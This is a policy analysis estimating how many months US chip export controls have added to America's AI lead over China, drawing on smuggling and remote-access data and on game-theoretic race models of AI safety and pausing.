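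The requests do show how much difference looser licensing could have made. Since an H200 counts as one H100e, 3.4 million of them would have raised IFP's total for China from 4.6 million to 8 million. By IFP's conversion of compute into time, that would have cut the American lead by about two and a half months without distillation, and by a little over one month with it. The 880,000 approved chips would have cut it by less than a month either way. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* similarly estimates that three million H200s would give China more AI compute than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

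### Smuggling

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers moved AI chips equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China through the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate is about a third of the compute physically in China, and at the top of the range smuggled chips would make up most of it.

Epoch AI estimated the amount of smuggling in two ways. It first added up the cases that prosecutors and journalists had alleged, which come to nearly 300,000 H100e. Two cases dominate the list. Employees of the server maker Supermicro face charges over $2.5 billion of diverted Nvidia hardware, and Bloomberg found that Megaspeed had tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centres than it had imported. To account for undetected smuggling, Epoch AI assumed a detection rate between 10% and 80%, with a median of 25%, partly by analogy with tax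 evasion and corporate fraud. The second method multiplied the number of black-market dealers in China by the number of chips each one probably sold. The first method gives a median of 530,000 H100e and the second 700,000.

The agreement between the two offers limited reassurance because both depend on thin reporting about a hidden trade. ChinaTalk's estimate for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 when the Supermicro charges became public. Trade statistics provide some independent support. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

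Smuggled chips are also worth less to a developer than the same number of legal ones. Dealers charge perhaps one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, and Nvidia will not service a large cluster built from them. However, a developer that needs a few thousand good chips can evidently get them.

### Remote access

Renting chips abroad has probably weakened the controls more than smuggling has, and it was mostly legal until November 2026. According to Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, IFP put rented chips at about a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and expected a third by the end of 2027. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* (November 2026) puts the share at about a fifth, or a third if one counts only clusters large enough for frontier training, which include about 1.2 million H100e of rented chips. In April ChinaTalk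 had doubted that Chinese companies could use rented chips for large-scale training, because of the distance. It now considers them the compute that Chinese labs are already using for frontier work.

Other evidence supports the newer view. The Carnegie Endowment wrote in May 2026 that Alibaba and ByteDance seemed to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claims to have found signs of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in six leading models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group. If he is right, the companies must have rented or smuggled the chips, because Chinese companies cannot legally import them. He published the claim on X, and it deserves some caution until others have checked his method.

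By ChinaTalk's count, about 94% of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants is in three data centres in the Malaysian state of Johor. That makes renting easier to police than smuggling, at least while it stays there. Chinese tenants could move to data centres in the United States, which the November rule did not cover when BIS issued it, although ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify this. King (2026) calculated in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could raise China's compute by more than 60%, but nobody outside the cloud companies knows the real share.

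### How much of the shortage comes from the controls

Chinese companies would own fewer AI chips than American ones even under free trade, because they have less money to spend. Heffernan cites Goldman Sachs projections that five American technology companies will spend about $764 billion on capital investment in 2026, and China's four main ones about $102 billion. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Kyle Chan testified to the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party in April 2026 that the Chinese industry is constrained by its access to both large-scale compute and capital.

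A supporter of the controls can answer that they are partly responsible for the low spending, because a company has less reason to build data centres if it can fill them only with inferior chips. On this view, the licence applications for 3.4 million chips are evidence that customers had the money to buy chips but could not get them.

The applications probably overstate demand, though. At an assumed price of $25,000 each, 3.4 million H200s would cost $85 billion, most of what the four companies were going to spend all year on everything from land to power supplies. Applicants may have asked for more than they wanted because they expected BIS to cut the number, and Beijing had its own reasons for discouraging some purchases.

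The controls have very likely reduced China's compute meaningfully, even though there are several ways around them. If Chinese companies could buy chips freely and spent what they now plan to spend, the American advantage in training compute might be about eight to one instead of sixteen to one. If free trade also led them to invest much more, it might be four to one. A lower ratio is hard to defend while their revenues are so much smaller than those of American companies.

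### How far Chinese models trail

The best-known measure of model quality across countries is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI measures the lag by checking how much earlier an American model reached a Chinese model's score. It finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. IFP's estimate of 6.5 months comes from the same index, so it does not independently confirm Epoch AI's figure.

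Epoch AI reports that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones, which their developers keep on their own servers, by an average of four months since January 2026. People sometimes quote this shorter lag as China's, an easy mistake because many leading open-weight models are Chinese. But a closed Chinese model could be ahead of every open one, and a good American open-weight model would shorten the open-weight lag even if Chinese developers had made no progress.

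Other measures suggest both smaller and larger gaps. On Arena, a site where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, the top American model had 1,503 points in March 2026 and the top Chinese one 1,464. If the points work like chess ratings, users would prefer the American model about 56% of the time, a difference they would barely notice in ordinary use. In cybersecurity the gap looks wider. Heffernan reports that a joint American and British assessment found Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, significantly below the most recent American models. That assessment covers only one model in one field, and "significantly below" can't be converted into a lag in months.

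These measures of the American lead share some weaknesses. Developers can tune their models to well-known benchmarks, which makes a follower that cares about its ranking look stronger than it is. Testers can score only the models they can use, so if American companies hold back their strongest systems, as some have for safety reasons, the real lead is longer than the measured one.

*Two Loops* (2026), from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, credits American compute for keeping the top US models a step ahead of Chinese ones, but adds that the gap "narrowed dramatically in 2025". The controls were fairly tight for much of that year, which is awkward for their supporters. A supporter could reply that Chinese companies were also renting more chips abroad, and that the gap would have narrowed further without the controls. Both replies are plausible, and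 benchmark results cannot settle the matter.

### What Chinese developers say

Chinese developers have complained fairly consistently about a lack of compute, often with no obvious reason to please Washington. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. DeepSeek wrote in its late 2025 technical report on V3.2 that the model had narrower knowledge than the best closed models because it was trained with less compute.

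eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) reported similar caution in January 2026. Justin Lin, who then led work on Alibaba's Qwen models, said that month that serving customers used up most of his team's compute, while American rivals could devote large amounts to research on the next generation.

These statements deserve some weight because the people making them know what they would do with more chips, but they aren't neutral. Blaming a foreign ban for his company's second place lets a founder avoid blaming himself, and claiming a shortage may help him get subsidised compute from the state. RAND found that limited compute forces Chinese companies to choose between improving their models now and preparing for further sanctions. The harm from that tradeoff would not appear in any benchmark until later.

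### Why the gap is not larger

The measured lead is 6.5 months, about half the expected 13 months. The difference has several possible explanations, and they have different implications for the controls.

IFP mainly credits distillation for Chinese developers' ability to stay close with less compute. A developer sends a very large number of questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers, which is much cheaper than learning to produce such answers from scratch. IFP estimates that distillation erases roughly half the lead that compute would otherwise give the United States. China has rejected American accusations of aggressive and malicious distillation, and its embassy called those against Moonshot "entirely unfounded". Chip controls do little to stop distillation, though it mostly lets a follower stay close, since the stronger model must first exist and be open to customers.

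Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists other ways for a developer with little compute to keep up, such as finding better algorithms and data faster than rivals with more compute, or copying those rivals' innovations. DeepSeek came close to OpenAI on some benchmarks with a fraction of the training compute. Some of this efficiency is probably a response to the controls, in which case the controls have partly offset their own effect. But Chinese labs publish many of their methods, so an American company with sixteen times the compute can use them too. Efficient training therefore helps explain how Chinese labs stay close, but it is weaker evidence that they will overtake American ones.

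Leaks and theft could also play a part, since an engineer can take a training method to a new employer and a thief can copy a model's weights. There is no good public estimate of how much they contribute.

The early stockpiles helped. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, a chip that Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. If stockpiles had been the whole explanation, the gap should have begun to widen as those chips aged. Rented and smuggled chips have so far replaced them, so the November 2026 rule will be a better test of the effects of a real shortage than anything before it.

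### Training a model and running it

Distillation reduces the compute needed to train a model but does not help much with running it for millions of users. A distilled or stolen model uses as much compute to answer a question as any other model of the same size. The controls may therefore limit how widely Chinese companies can offer AI more than they limit how good the AI is.

After Moonshot released Kimi K3, demand brought the company close to its server limit, and it paused new subscriptions while it added capacity, according to Creative Strategies' *China's AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips*. Memory matters more for running models than for training them. Epoch AI estimates in *AI chips* that the world's capacity to run AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, grew 4.6 times in a year, while its raw computing power grew only 2.6 times. China is especially short of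 memory. Epoch AI finds that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as Huawei in 2026.

China nonetheless runs a great deal of AI. A spokesperson for its statistics bureau said in July that average daily use had reached several hundred trillion tokens, the small chunks of text that models process, according to Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026*. Token counts are a poor guide to quality, because a small model uses far less compute per token than a large one. Chinese companies can also get around the chip shortage by releasing their models' weights. When an American business downloads a Chinese model and runs it on American servers, Moonshot or DeepSeek needs no chips to serve it, though it earns little or nothing from the use.

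The distinction between training and running models may matter less in future. As companies use AI agents to do AI research, a developer that can run more agents can also improve its next model faster. A chip shortage that now mainly limits sales would then also slow progress, and IFP's exchange rate would understate the effect of the controls.

### How many months the controls gain

Nobody can observe how large the gap between American and Chinese AI would be without the controls, because China has been unable to buy chips freely since October 2022 and too much else changed at the same time. ChatGPT set off an American spending boom less than two months after the first rule. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, so the United States would have had some lead even without the controls.

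The best available substitute is to choose a plausible ratio of compute without the controls and convert it into months of lead. The table starts from IFP's figures, in which a sixteen-to-one compute advantage would bring a 13-month lead and distillation removes half of that lead.

| US training-compute advantage without the controls | US lead without the controls (months) | Months the controls add |
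|---|---|---|
| 16 to 1 (the controls change nothing) | 6.5 | 0 |
| 8 to 1 | 4.9 | 1.6 |
| 4 to 1 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 2 to 1 | 1.6 | 4.9 |

The present spending ratio is close to eight to one, and four to one would require Chinese companies to invest much more than they plan to. On these assumptions, the controls add one and a half to three and a half months. If American companies stopped distillation entirely, every number in the table would double.

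This is consistent with Anthropic's much bolder claim that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by ending both distillation and evasion of the controls. IFP's calculation without distillation gives a lead of about the low end of that range. So most of the gain would come from protecting American models against copying rather than from restricting chips. Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies concerned and would benefit commercially from both steps.

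The November rule could add some delay. ChinaTalk estimates that, by the end of 2028, Chinese companies would be a bit more than a month behind the amount of compute they would have had without the rule for every ten percentage points of rented compute it stops. The six-month delay in its title would therefore require stopping roughly half of rented compute. ChinaTalk warns that the gap in model quality is probably narrower than the gap in compute. If China's compute doubles in a little over a year, as IFP projects, a six-month delay leaves Chinese companies with about a quarter less compute than they would otherwise have. By IFP's conversion from compute to model delay, their models would arrive about one month later. The effect could be smaller still, depending on enforcement. BIS will decide how broadly to read the exemption for recommender systems, and American authorities are already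 investigating whether Megaspeed diverted restricted chips to China under the earlier rules.

The estimate could be too high, because scarcity may have pushed Chinese engineers to find savings they would otherwise have missed. It could also be too low, because scarcity may have prevented experiments and discoveries that a comparison of training compute leaves out. Allowing for both possibilities, the evidence supports a gain of one to five months so far, most likely two or three. The six months used in the worked example therefore overstates the gain.

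## What a longer American lead is worth if China is racing, and if it is not

The value of the two or three months that the controls have probably added to the American lead depends on how American developers and China behave. The extra time reduces the risk of an AI catastrophe if American developers use it to make their models safer before building stronger ones. It can also keep a hostile government from gaining a military advantage. It is worth less if that government would have slowed down anyway, or if American companies use it to race each other.

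### Spending a lead

A country that is ahead can slow down for a while without falling behind, which some AI safety researchers call spending or burning the lead. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, Marsh describes a plan in which the US government would build a lead of at least a year, develop the most capable AI that people can still control, and use the remaining time to have that AI work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Marsh thinks this would be much worse than a verified agreement with China but better than leaving matters to the companies. The measured US lead is a little over six months, about half the minimum the plan needs.

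Nobody knows how much an extra month improves safety, but the economist Gan (2026) gives some numbers to work with in *Agreements Have a Clock*. The paper models the period between AI that automates the work of machine-learning engineers and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Both figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan presents them as illustrations. In the model, each month of ordinary safety research cuts the danger at every later stage by about 8%.

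On those figures, a leader that paused for two or three months at the start would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to between 66% and 69%, if its compute did not grow during the pause. If the chance at full speed were 25%, the same pause would lower it to between 20% and 22%. Either reduction would be worth a great deal, because the catastrophe could kill most people.

However, Gan places three quarters of the danger in the last three months of the period. Safety research done earlier still helps then, but the 2026 lead allows a pause in those months, when a pause would matter most, only to the extent that the lead lasts until then.

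### How a gap affects the leader's caution

The leader also has to want to slow down. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple model of why it might. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability c, which reflects its talent and resources, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − s.

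In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021), a team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity toward the rival. An enmity of 0.4 means that the team considers a rival's victory 40% as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can win only by going just below s − Δ, which gives it a payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. The laggard therefore holds back only if

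(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

So the leader chooses s = Δ/e, the most safety it can afford without tempting the laggard to undercut it. If Δ is at least as large as e, it can choose complete safety. With an enmity of 0.8, the risk falls steadily as the gap widens:

| Capability gap | Leader's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 25% |
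| 0.8 | 1.00 | 0% |

This reverses if the laggard catches up. Suppose the leader's capability is 1.5 and the laggard's is 0.9, a gap of 0.6, and the leader chooses a safety of 0.75. The laggard then gets more chips and reaches 1.3. It can now win with any safety below 0.55, which is worth about 0.55 to it, compared with 0.15 if it lets the leader win. To stay ahead, the leader has to cut its safety to 0.25. The laggard would then have to go down to 0.05 to win, and would get no more than by losing. The risk of disaster rises from 25% to 75%.

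The laggard's expected payoff also falls, from 0.15 to 0.05, because it still loses the race and the winner is now more likely to cause a disaster. In this model, a Chinese government that was behind would gain nothing by narrowing the gap without overtaking, and American controls that kept it behind would leave it better off. Beijing is unlikely to agree, partly because the model leaves out everything else that countries do with chips.

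In the formula, safety depends on the gap divided by the enmity, so halving the enmity improves safety as much as doubling the gap. A policy that widened the gap by half but also raised the laggard's enmity by half would leave the risk unchanged. Bova and colleagues describe a way to reduce enmity that requires no gap, in which companies commit to donating part of any enormous profits from AI. If the winner had to give half its prize to causes that all the teams valued as highly as winning, the effective enmity would halve.

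Armstrong and colleagues call the model simplified and note that it leaves out several possibilities, such as that teams might have only a rough idea of each other's capabilities, feel different degrees of enmity toward different rivals, or adjust their precautions over time. The model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster and that capability decides the race with certainty, so in the two-team example the more reckless laggard never wins.

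### Uncertainty about who is ahead

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relax the last assumption. Two states compete, and each has a performance k, which is its capability minus its safety. The chance that the first state wins is

exp(m × k₁) / (exp(m × k₁) + exp(m × k₂)),

where m is the decisiveness of the race. If the first state's performance is 0.2 higher, it wins 55% of the time when m is 1 and 88% of the time when m is 10. With low decisiveness, luck matters a lot, cutting corners gains little, and both states are careful. In general, the more decisive the race, the more dangerous it is.

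Emery-Xu and colleagues also examine how safety depends on what the states know. If each state knows both capabilities, they may find that they are far apart and compete less, or find that they are close and drastically reduce safety. The second effect dominates when the race is very decisive. In one simulation with high enmity, sharing the information is safer when m, the decisiveness of the race, is below about 6 and more dangerous above that. The race is always safest when neither state knows even its own capability.

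A longer lead from chip controls makes American officials more careful only if they believe they have it. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of the missile race of the 1950s. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of them as early as 1959. The United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4, and by 1965 the United States had over a thousand. The large American lead did not lead to restraint because American officials thought they were behind. Estimates of China's lag in AI range from a few months to more than a year, so officials who want to believe that China is close can easily find an estimate to support them.

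The model has acknowledged limits. It takes as given what each state knows, although real states spy on each other, exaggerate and conceal information. Both states know how decisive the race is, and that never changes. Budgets are fixed, so a state cannot choose to stay out of the race, and the states cannot make agreements.

A wider gap can even raise the risk. In Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), states can use a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. The laggard waits if the rivals are only moderately hostile or if it is far behind. But a hostile laggard that is fairly close gambles on winning by cutting corners, and the shared risk falls if that laggard catches up. Stafford and colleagues compare it to a runner who is too close to give up but knows that the only way to win is to cheat.

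A few extra months of lead may not always help. If China is hostile and capable, moving it from level with the United States to slightly behind could make it more reckless, and only a much larger gap would make it give up. The models don't show which effect a gap of six or eight months would have.

### When both sides can slow down

In these models a state chooses how careful to be, but not how to vary its speed over time. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two companies change speed at any time, from a complete pause to racing flat out. A safety threshold, representing what researchers and institutions can handle, rises at a fixed speed g, slower than a racing company. While the better of the two companies' models is above the threshold, a disaster that ends both companies' profits can happen at any time, and the risk may grow as the model gets further above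 the threshold. Until a disaster happens, each company's profit grows with its own progress at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at rate β.

Fudenberg and Koh sum up the danger of racing in one number, the effective danger. It is the constant rate of disaster that would make racing from the threshold worth as much to a company as it actually is. The outcome depends on whether this number falls below, between or above two cutoffs, (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. In one of their examples α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If the effective danger is below 0.5, a safe pace cannot last, because either company would gain by breaking away. If it is above 1, racing forever is not stable, because a leader would do better by slowing down for a while, even against a rival that never does. Between the cutoffs, both patterns are stable, and the companies will race or keep a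 safe pace depending on which they expect of each other.

At an effective danger of 0.9, two companies that start level and keep to the safe pace get 0.40 each, measured against their starting profits. If they both race, they get about 0.345 each. But if a company has a slight lead and its rival will race regardless, it gets 0.3396 by slowing down and 0.3448 by racing, so it races even though the difference is small.

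In the cooperative pattern, the laggard races until it has caught up and only then slows down, while the leader waits for it. A suspicious American official would be alarmed to see a Chinese company race toward the frontier, but would learn little about whether the company would slow down once it caught up. The leader's head start has no lasting value in this pattern, because the leader gives it up.

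Secrecy makes the cooperative pattern harder to sustain. A company that hides its newest models and races for six months while its rival keeps to half speed gains a lead worth three months of racing before anyone finds out. If the danger is 0.9 at every level above the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh's formula implies that cheating is worth 0.345 if the rival notices at once and 0.417 if it never notices. Honest pacing is worth 0.40, so a company gains by cheating if it can keep its models secret for long enough.

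Fudenberg and Koh model profit-seeking firms and say only that they think the results might apply to the United States and China. They note that companies that cared about harm to the public would find restraint easier. In the model, the safety threshold rises at the same speed whatever the companies do, so a leader can wait for safety research but cannot speed it up.

### How long a pause could last

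A government considering a pause wants to know how quickly its rival could catch up by cheating. In Gan's two-country model, the follower advances by doing its own research, which depends on its compute, and by learning from the leader, which closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month. The follower learns less from the leader as the gap narrows, so it takes longer to catch a halted leader than its lag suggests. A follower six months behind, which at first gets 81% of its progress from the leader, needs 12 months to catch up.

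If the follower had as much compute as the leader but were still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months. To deter it from cheating, inspectors would need to do about 2.7 times as much monitoring as they would with the compute gap.

In Gan's example, an agreement to pause can hold as long as the follower would need at least 6.89 months to catch up in secret. Below that limit, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than either country gains from cooperating. The follower starts at 12 months, but compute keeps growing during the pause, so its catch-up time shrinks and reaches the limit after 18.9 months. The agreement would last 31.8 months if monitoring cost half as much, or 25.5 months if both countries did matching safety research that each could verify. If the follower had as much compute as the leader, its catch-up time would be below the limit from the first day.

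The best reason to value the controls even if Beijing would agree to a pause is that a country with fewer chips takes longer to break out of an agreement, so its rival can sign one with less fear. The controls probably add much less to that delay than the contrast between 12 and 4.4 months suggests, because China would not have reached parity without them. American companies might still have had four to eight times China's compute for training.

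Gan's results depend on assumed gains and losses for each country, an assumed path for the follower, and calibration targets taken from a scenario. The model also counts monitoring only as a use of resources, although inspectors in a data centre learn things that its owner wants to hide. Some governments refuse arms control mainly for that reason.

### Three Beijings in the race models

The race models don't distinguish between a racing, a conditional and a sincere Beijing, but their enmity parameter roughly captures the difference. A racing Beijing considers an American victory almost as bad as a disaster, while a sincere Beijing considers disaster far worse than losing to the United States. The formula s ≤ Δ/e describes what tempts the laggard, so the relevant enmity is that of the laggard, here China. The table uses invented enmities of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2 for the racing, conditional and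 sincere cases respectively, and assumes that the controls widen the gap from 0.2 to 0.3.

| | China's enmity | Risk at a gap of 0.2 | Risk at a gap of 0.3 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing Beijing | 0.8 | 75% | 62.5% | 12.5 points |
| Conditional Beijing | 0.4 | 50% | 25% | 25 points |
| Sincere Beijing | 0.2 | 0% | 0% | none |

The sincere row is as expected, because the leader doesn't need extra room if the laggard won't cut corners. The conditional row is more surprising, since the worked example of the no-regret test used the assumption that time gained was worth half as much against a conditional Beijing as against a racing one. In this model it is worth twice as much, because a moderately hostile rival stops trying to catch up sooner and each step in the gap adds more caution.

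That advantage holds only if the two countries cannot reach an agreement. If China's decision to race depends on what the United States does, they might reach one, and joint restraint could bring the risk well below 25%. The lead would then matter mainly as protection against cheating, the case to which Gan's comparison of compute applies. The size of the lead can also affect whether the two countries reach an agreement. Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the laggard gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the prize for being first is large, such a pact can prevent a race only for some sizes of lead.

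The controls could also raise Beijing's enmity. If a sincere Beijing took them as proof of American hostility and its enmity rose from 0.2 to 0.4, the risk at a gap of 0.3 would be 25%, up from zero without the controls. If a conditional Beijing's enmity rose from 0.4 to 0.6, the risk would stay at 50%, so the longer lead would not have reduced it. A racing Beijing's enmity is already close to the maximum of 1. Even if it reached 1, the risk would be 70%, slightly lower than before the controls.

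If Beijing is racing, a month of lead also has military value, even if nobody in the United States uses it for safety. If China's armed forces get an AI system three months later, their opponents have three more months to prepare a defence. How much this matters depends on how decisive the technology is. A three-month delay in better logistics software would hardly matter in a war over Taiwan, but a three-month delay in a system that could disable an opponent's command networks might. The November 2026 licence rule, like the earlier ones, applies to compute in general and doesn't distinguish between such systems.

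So the case for valuing a longer American lead is most reliable if China is racing. Even then, China may gamble if it is close enough to hope to catch up, and the lead helps only if the United States uses the extra time.

### The argument from fewer developers

Supporters of the controls have a good reply to the claim that a longer American lead is worth little if Beijing is sincere about AI safety. Any developer with enough compute to build frontier models can cause a catastrophe, whatever its government wants. Xi Jinping's concern about human control of AI does not mean that engineers at DeepSeek or Moonshot share it, and the leading Chinese companies had not published safety policies when critics last looked. If the controls leave fewer companies able to build dangerous systems, the risk falls whatever Beijing's intentions are. If that effect were large enough, it could make the controls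 a no-regret measure.

The race models partly support this. Armstrong and colleagues find that when two or more teams know each other's capabilities, the average risk is 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)), where n is the number of teams and μ is the highest possible capability. This holds when μ is no larger than e. If both are 1, the risk is 67% with two teams, 75% with three and 83% with five. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the race becomes more dangerous if the loser's tests can also cause a disaster. Each state then bears the burden of its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit, so both take fewer.

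The argument is weaker than it looks, partly because several American companies are already racing. By the same formula, removing one team from a field of three lowers the risk by about 8 points, but removing one from a field of five lowers it by only about 3. A Chinese company that is half a year behind is also less of a threat to the leader than the model's evenly matched teams, so removing it should help even less. And the controls have not removed any of the leading Chinese companies. They have made compute scarcer for companies that still release strong models, often with open weights that nobody can withdraw.

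As an exception, Armstrong and colleagues find that adding teams lowers the risk if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than corner-cutting. Only weak teams take big risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

The point about Beijing's control of its labs also depends on what "sincere" means. A Chinese government that took the risk of catastrophe seriously and could already require companies to publish safety policies would probably do so, and could go much further. Beijing licenses public AI services, and it can deny a company electricity, land or permission to operate. It would have the least control over models that Chinese companies train in rented data centres in Malaysia, where Chinese inspectors have no authority. The American rule on remote access could help a sincere Beijing by pushing that training back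 to places it can inspect, though it would be odd to expect Beijing to be grateful for the rule.

The argument adds something to the sincere column, but probably not much. In the worked example, the controls would break even in that column only if the benefit were worth six more points, as much as the whole value of the lead against a racing Beijing. An analyst who thinks Beijing cannot control its companies at all could reasonably value the benefit more highly, but would also have to expect less from any agreement with Beijing.

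### Whether American companies spend their lead

If China is racing, the case for the controls relies on American developers using the longer lead for safety. Their leaders seem to want to. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions could catch up. According to Fudenberg and Koh, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. More than 1,300 people working in the field have signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI development.

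Critics say that government intervention might mainly protect the profits of companies that are already ahead, and the companies' motives are hard to separate. The companies' actions matter more than their motives when judging the controls.

In this argument, China is the main objection to slowing down. Gan cites Amodei's essay for the worry that a government that restrains its own companies may lose its lead to a foreign programme, and chip controls are an obvious answer. Together with Anthropic's hope of a lead of one to two years, the essay amounts to a coherent plan in which the United States first builds a lead and then uses it to slow down.

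A longer American lead over China does not necessarily give the leading American company more time to be careful. In the race model, the leader's caution depends on its gap to the second-place company. If that company is also American and only two months behind, the leader can spend at most two months on caution, and slowing China's companies gives it no extra time. Chip controls widen the gap between countries, but much of the pressure to cut corners probably comes from the gap between American companies, which buy the same chips.

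Gan's companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), illustrates the size of that pressure with a model of three labs that compete for a commercial prize and share the risk of catastrophe. The labs race through the dangerous period in 18 months, whereas a rule that bound them all to the speed best for them jointly would stretch it to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%. If one lab follows the rule alone, its rivals slow down only part of the way, and the industry gets much less of the benefit. These numbers are again illustrative, and Gan assumes a particular division of the prize, but the 51-month difference is far larger than anything the controls have added.

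The agreement the companies did sign doesn't contain such a rule. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to four layers of safety controls and audits. It sets no penalties and does not address how fast they develop AI. Gan concludes that the accord won't slow the race, because each lab still gains as much from speeding up as it did before, though the audits may reduce risk in other ways.

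Some American companies have held back their strongest systems for safety reasons. This reduces misuse by outsiders, but it does not by itself use up any of the lead, because a company can keep improving a model internally while withholding it from customers. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, withholding a release could even do harm, because rivals see less of what the company has and find it harder to trust a promise to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators work inside the companies and report on progress before release.

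A pause in training would be better evidence, provided the company stopped while it was ahead and let a rival come closer. A halt of a few weeks to fix security problems after an accident would be weaker evidence, because a company with no lead would also need to fix them.

A supporter of the controls can fairly argue that a longer lead makes a binding American rule easier to pass, because opponents can no longer say that China would overtake the United States within months. Gan's work on agreements supports this. Some domestic rules that slow the leader late in the dangerous period raise global risk if the follower keeps racing, because the follower can then catch up when AI systems are already very powerful. Reducing the follower's own research, or what it learns from the leader, lets such rules slow the leader further before they raise that risk. The controls and a domestic speed rule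 would therefore each make the other more useful. As of December 2026 the United States has only the controls, so the time they gain goes mostly to companies still competing with one another.

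## Whether the controls speed up China's own chip industry

The controls could shorten the American lead in the long run if they push China to make chips it would otherwise have bought. Critics argue that when good foreign chips are scarce, Chinese companies have to buy from Huawei and other domestic firms, which then gain customers without having to beat Nvidia. Those sales fund improvements, as factories get better at making a chip by producing many of them and designers fix the problems users report. If the domestic chips improved enough, China would no longer depend on American ones, and the controls would lose their effect.

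Something like this seems to have happened with software. *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that DeepSeek optimised its V4 model for Huawei's Ascend chips and gave Huawei early access that it did not give Nvidia or AMD. *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands* (Chen, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that more than ten Chinese chipmakers had products ready to run a new SenseTime model on the day of its release in November. Developers with a free choice of chips would have had less reason to do this work, since most AI software already runs on Nvidia's.

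### What critics have to show

Supporters of the controls reply that China's drive for its own chips is older than the controls and would continue without them. FDD's *Why Export Controls Work* (2025), from a Washington think tank that favours tight controls, dates the drive to 2014, when Beijing set up a national fund to invest in chip factories, toolmakers and designers. A year later, the Made in China 2025 plan set chip self-sufficiency as an industrial goal. ITIF's *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* (2025), from a think tank that wants American companies to sell more chips to China, puts the first fund at 139 billion yuan in 2014 and its successors at 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion ($47.5 billion) in 2024.

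The 2024 fund, the only one that Beijing created after the October 2022 rule, is as large as the other two together. But the 2019 fund was 47% larger than its predecessor. The same growth would have made the 2024 fund about 300 billion yuan, so by this estimate the rule accounts for at most 45 billion yuan (about $6 billion) of it. The estimate is crude because it extrapolates from only two funds, and because the United States put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, so that year's fund may itself have been partly a reaction to American policy.

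The national funds are also only part of the money. ITIF quotes Chris Miller of Tufts University, who thinks Chinese governments at all levels have probably spent the equivalent of the CHIPS Act, the 2022 American subsidy law, virtually every year since 2014. The Semiconductor Industry Association counts well over $150 billion from 2014 through 2030, according to The Cipher Brief, a national-security news site. That could be as little as $10 billion a year, far below Miller's estimate, so the two estimates probably cover different things.

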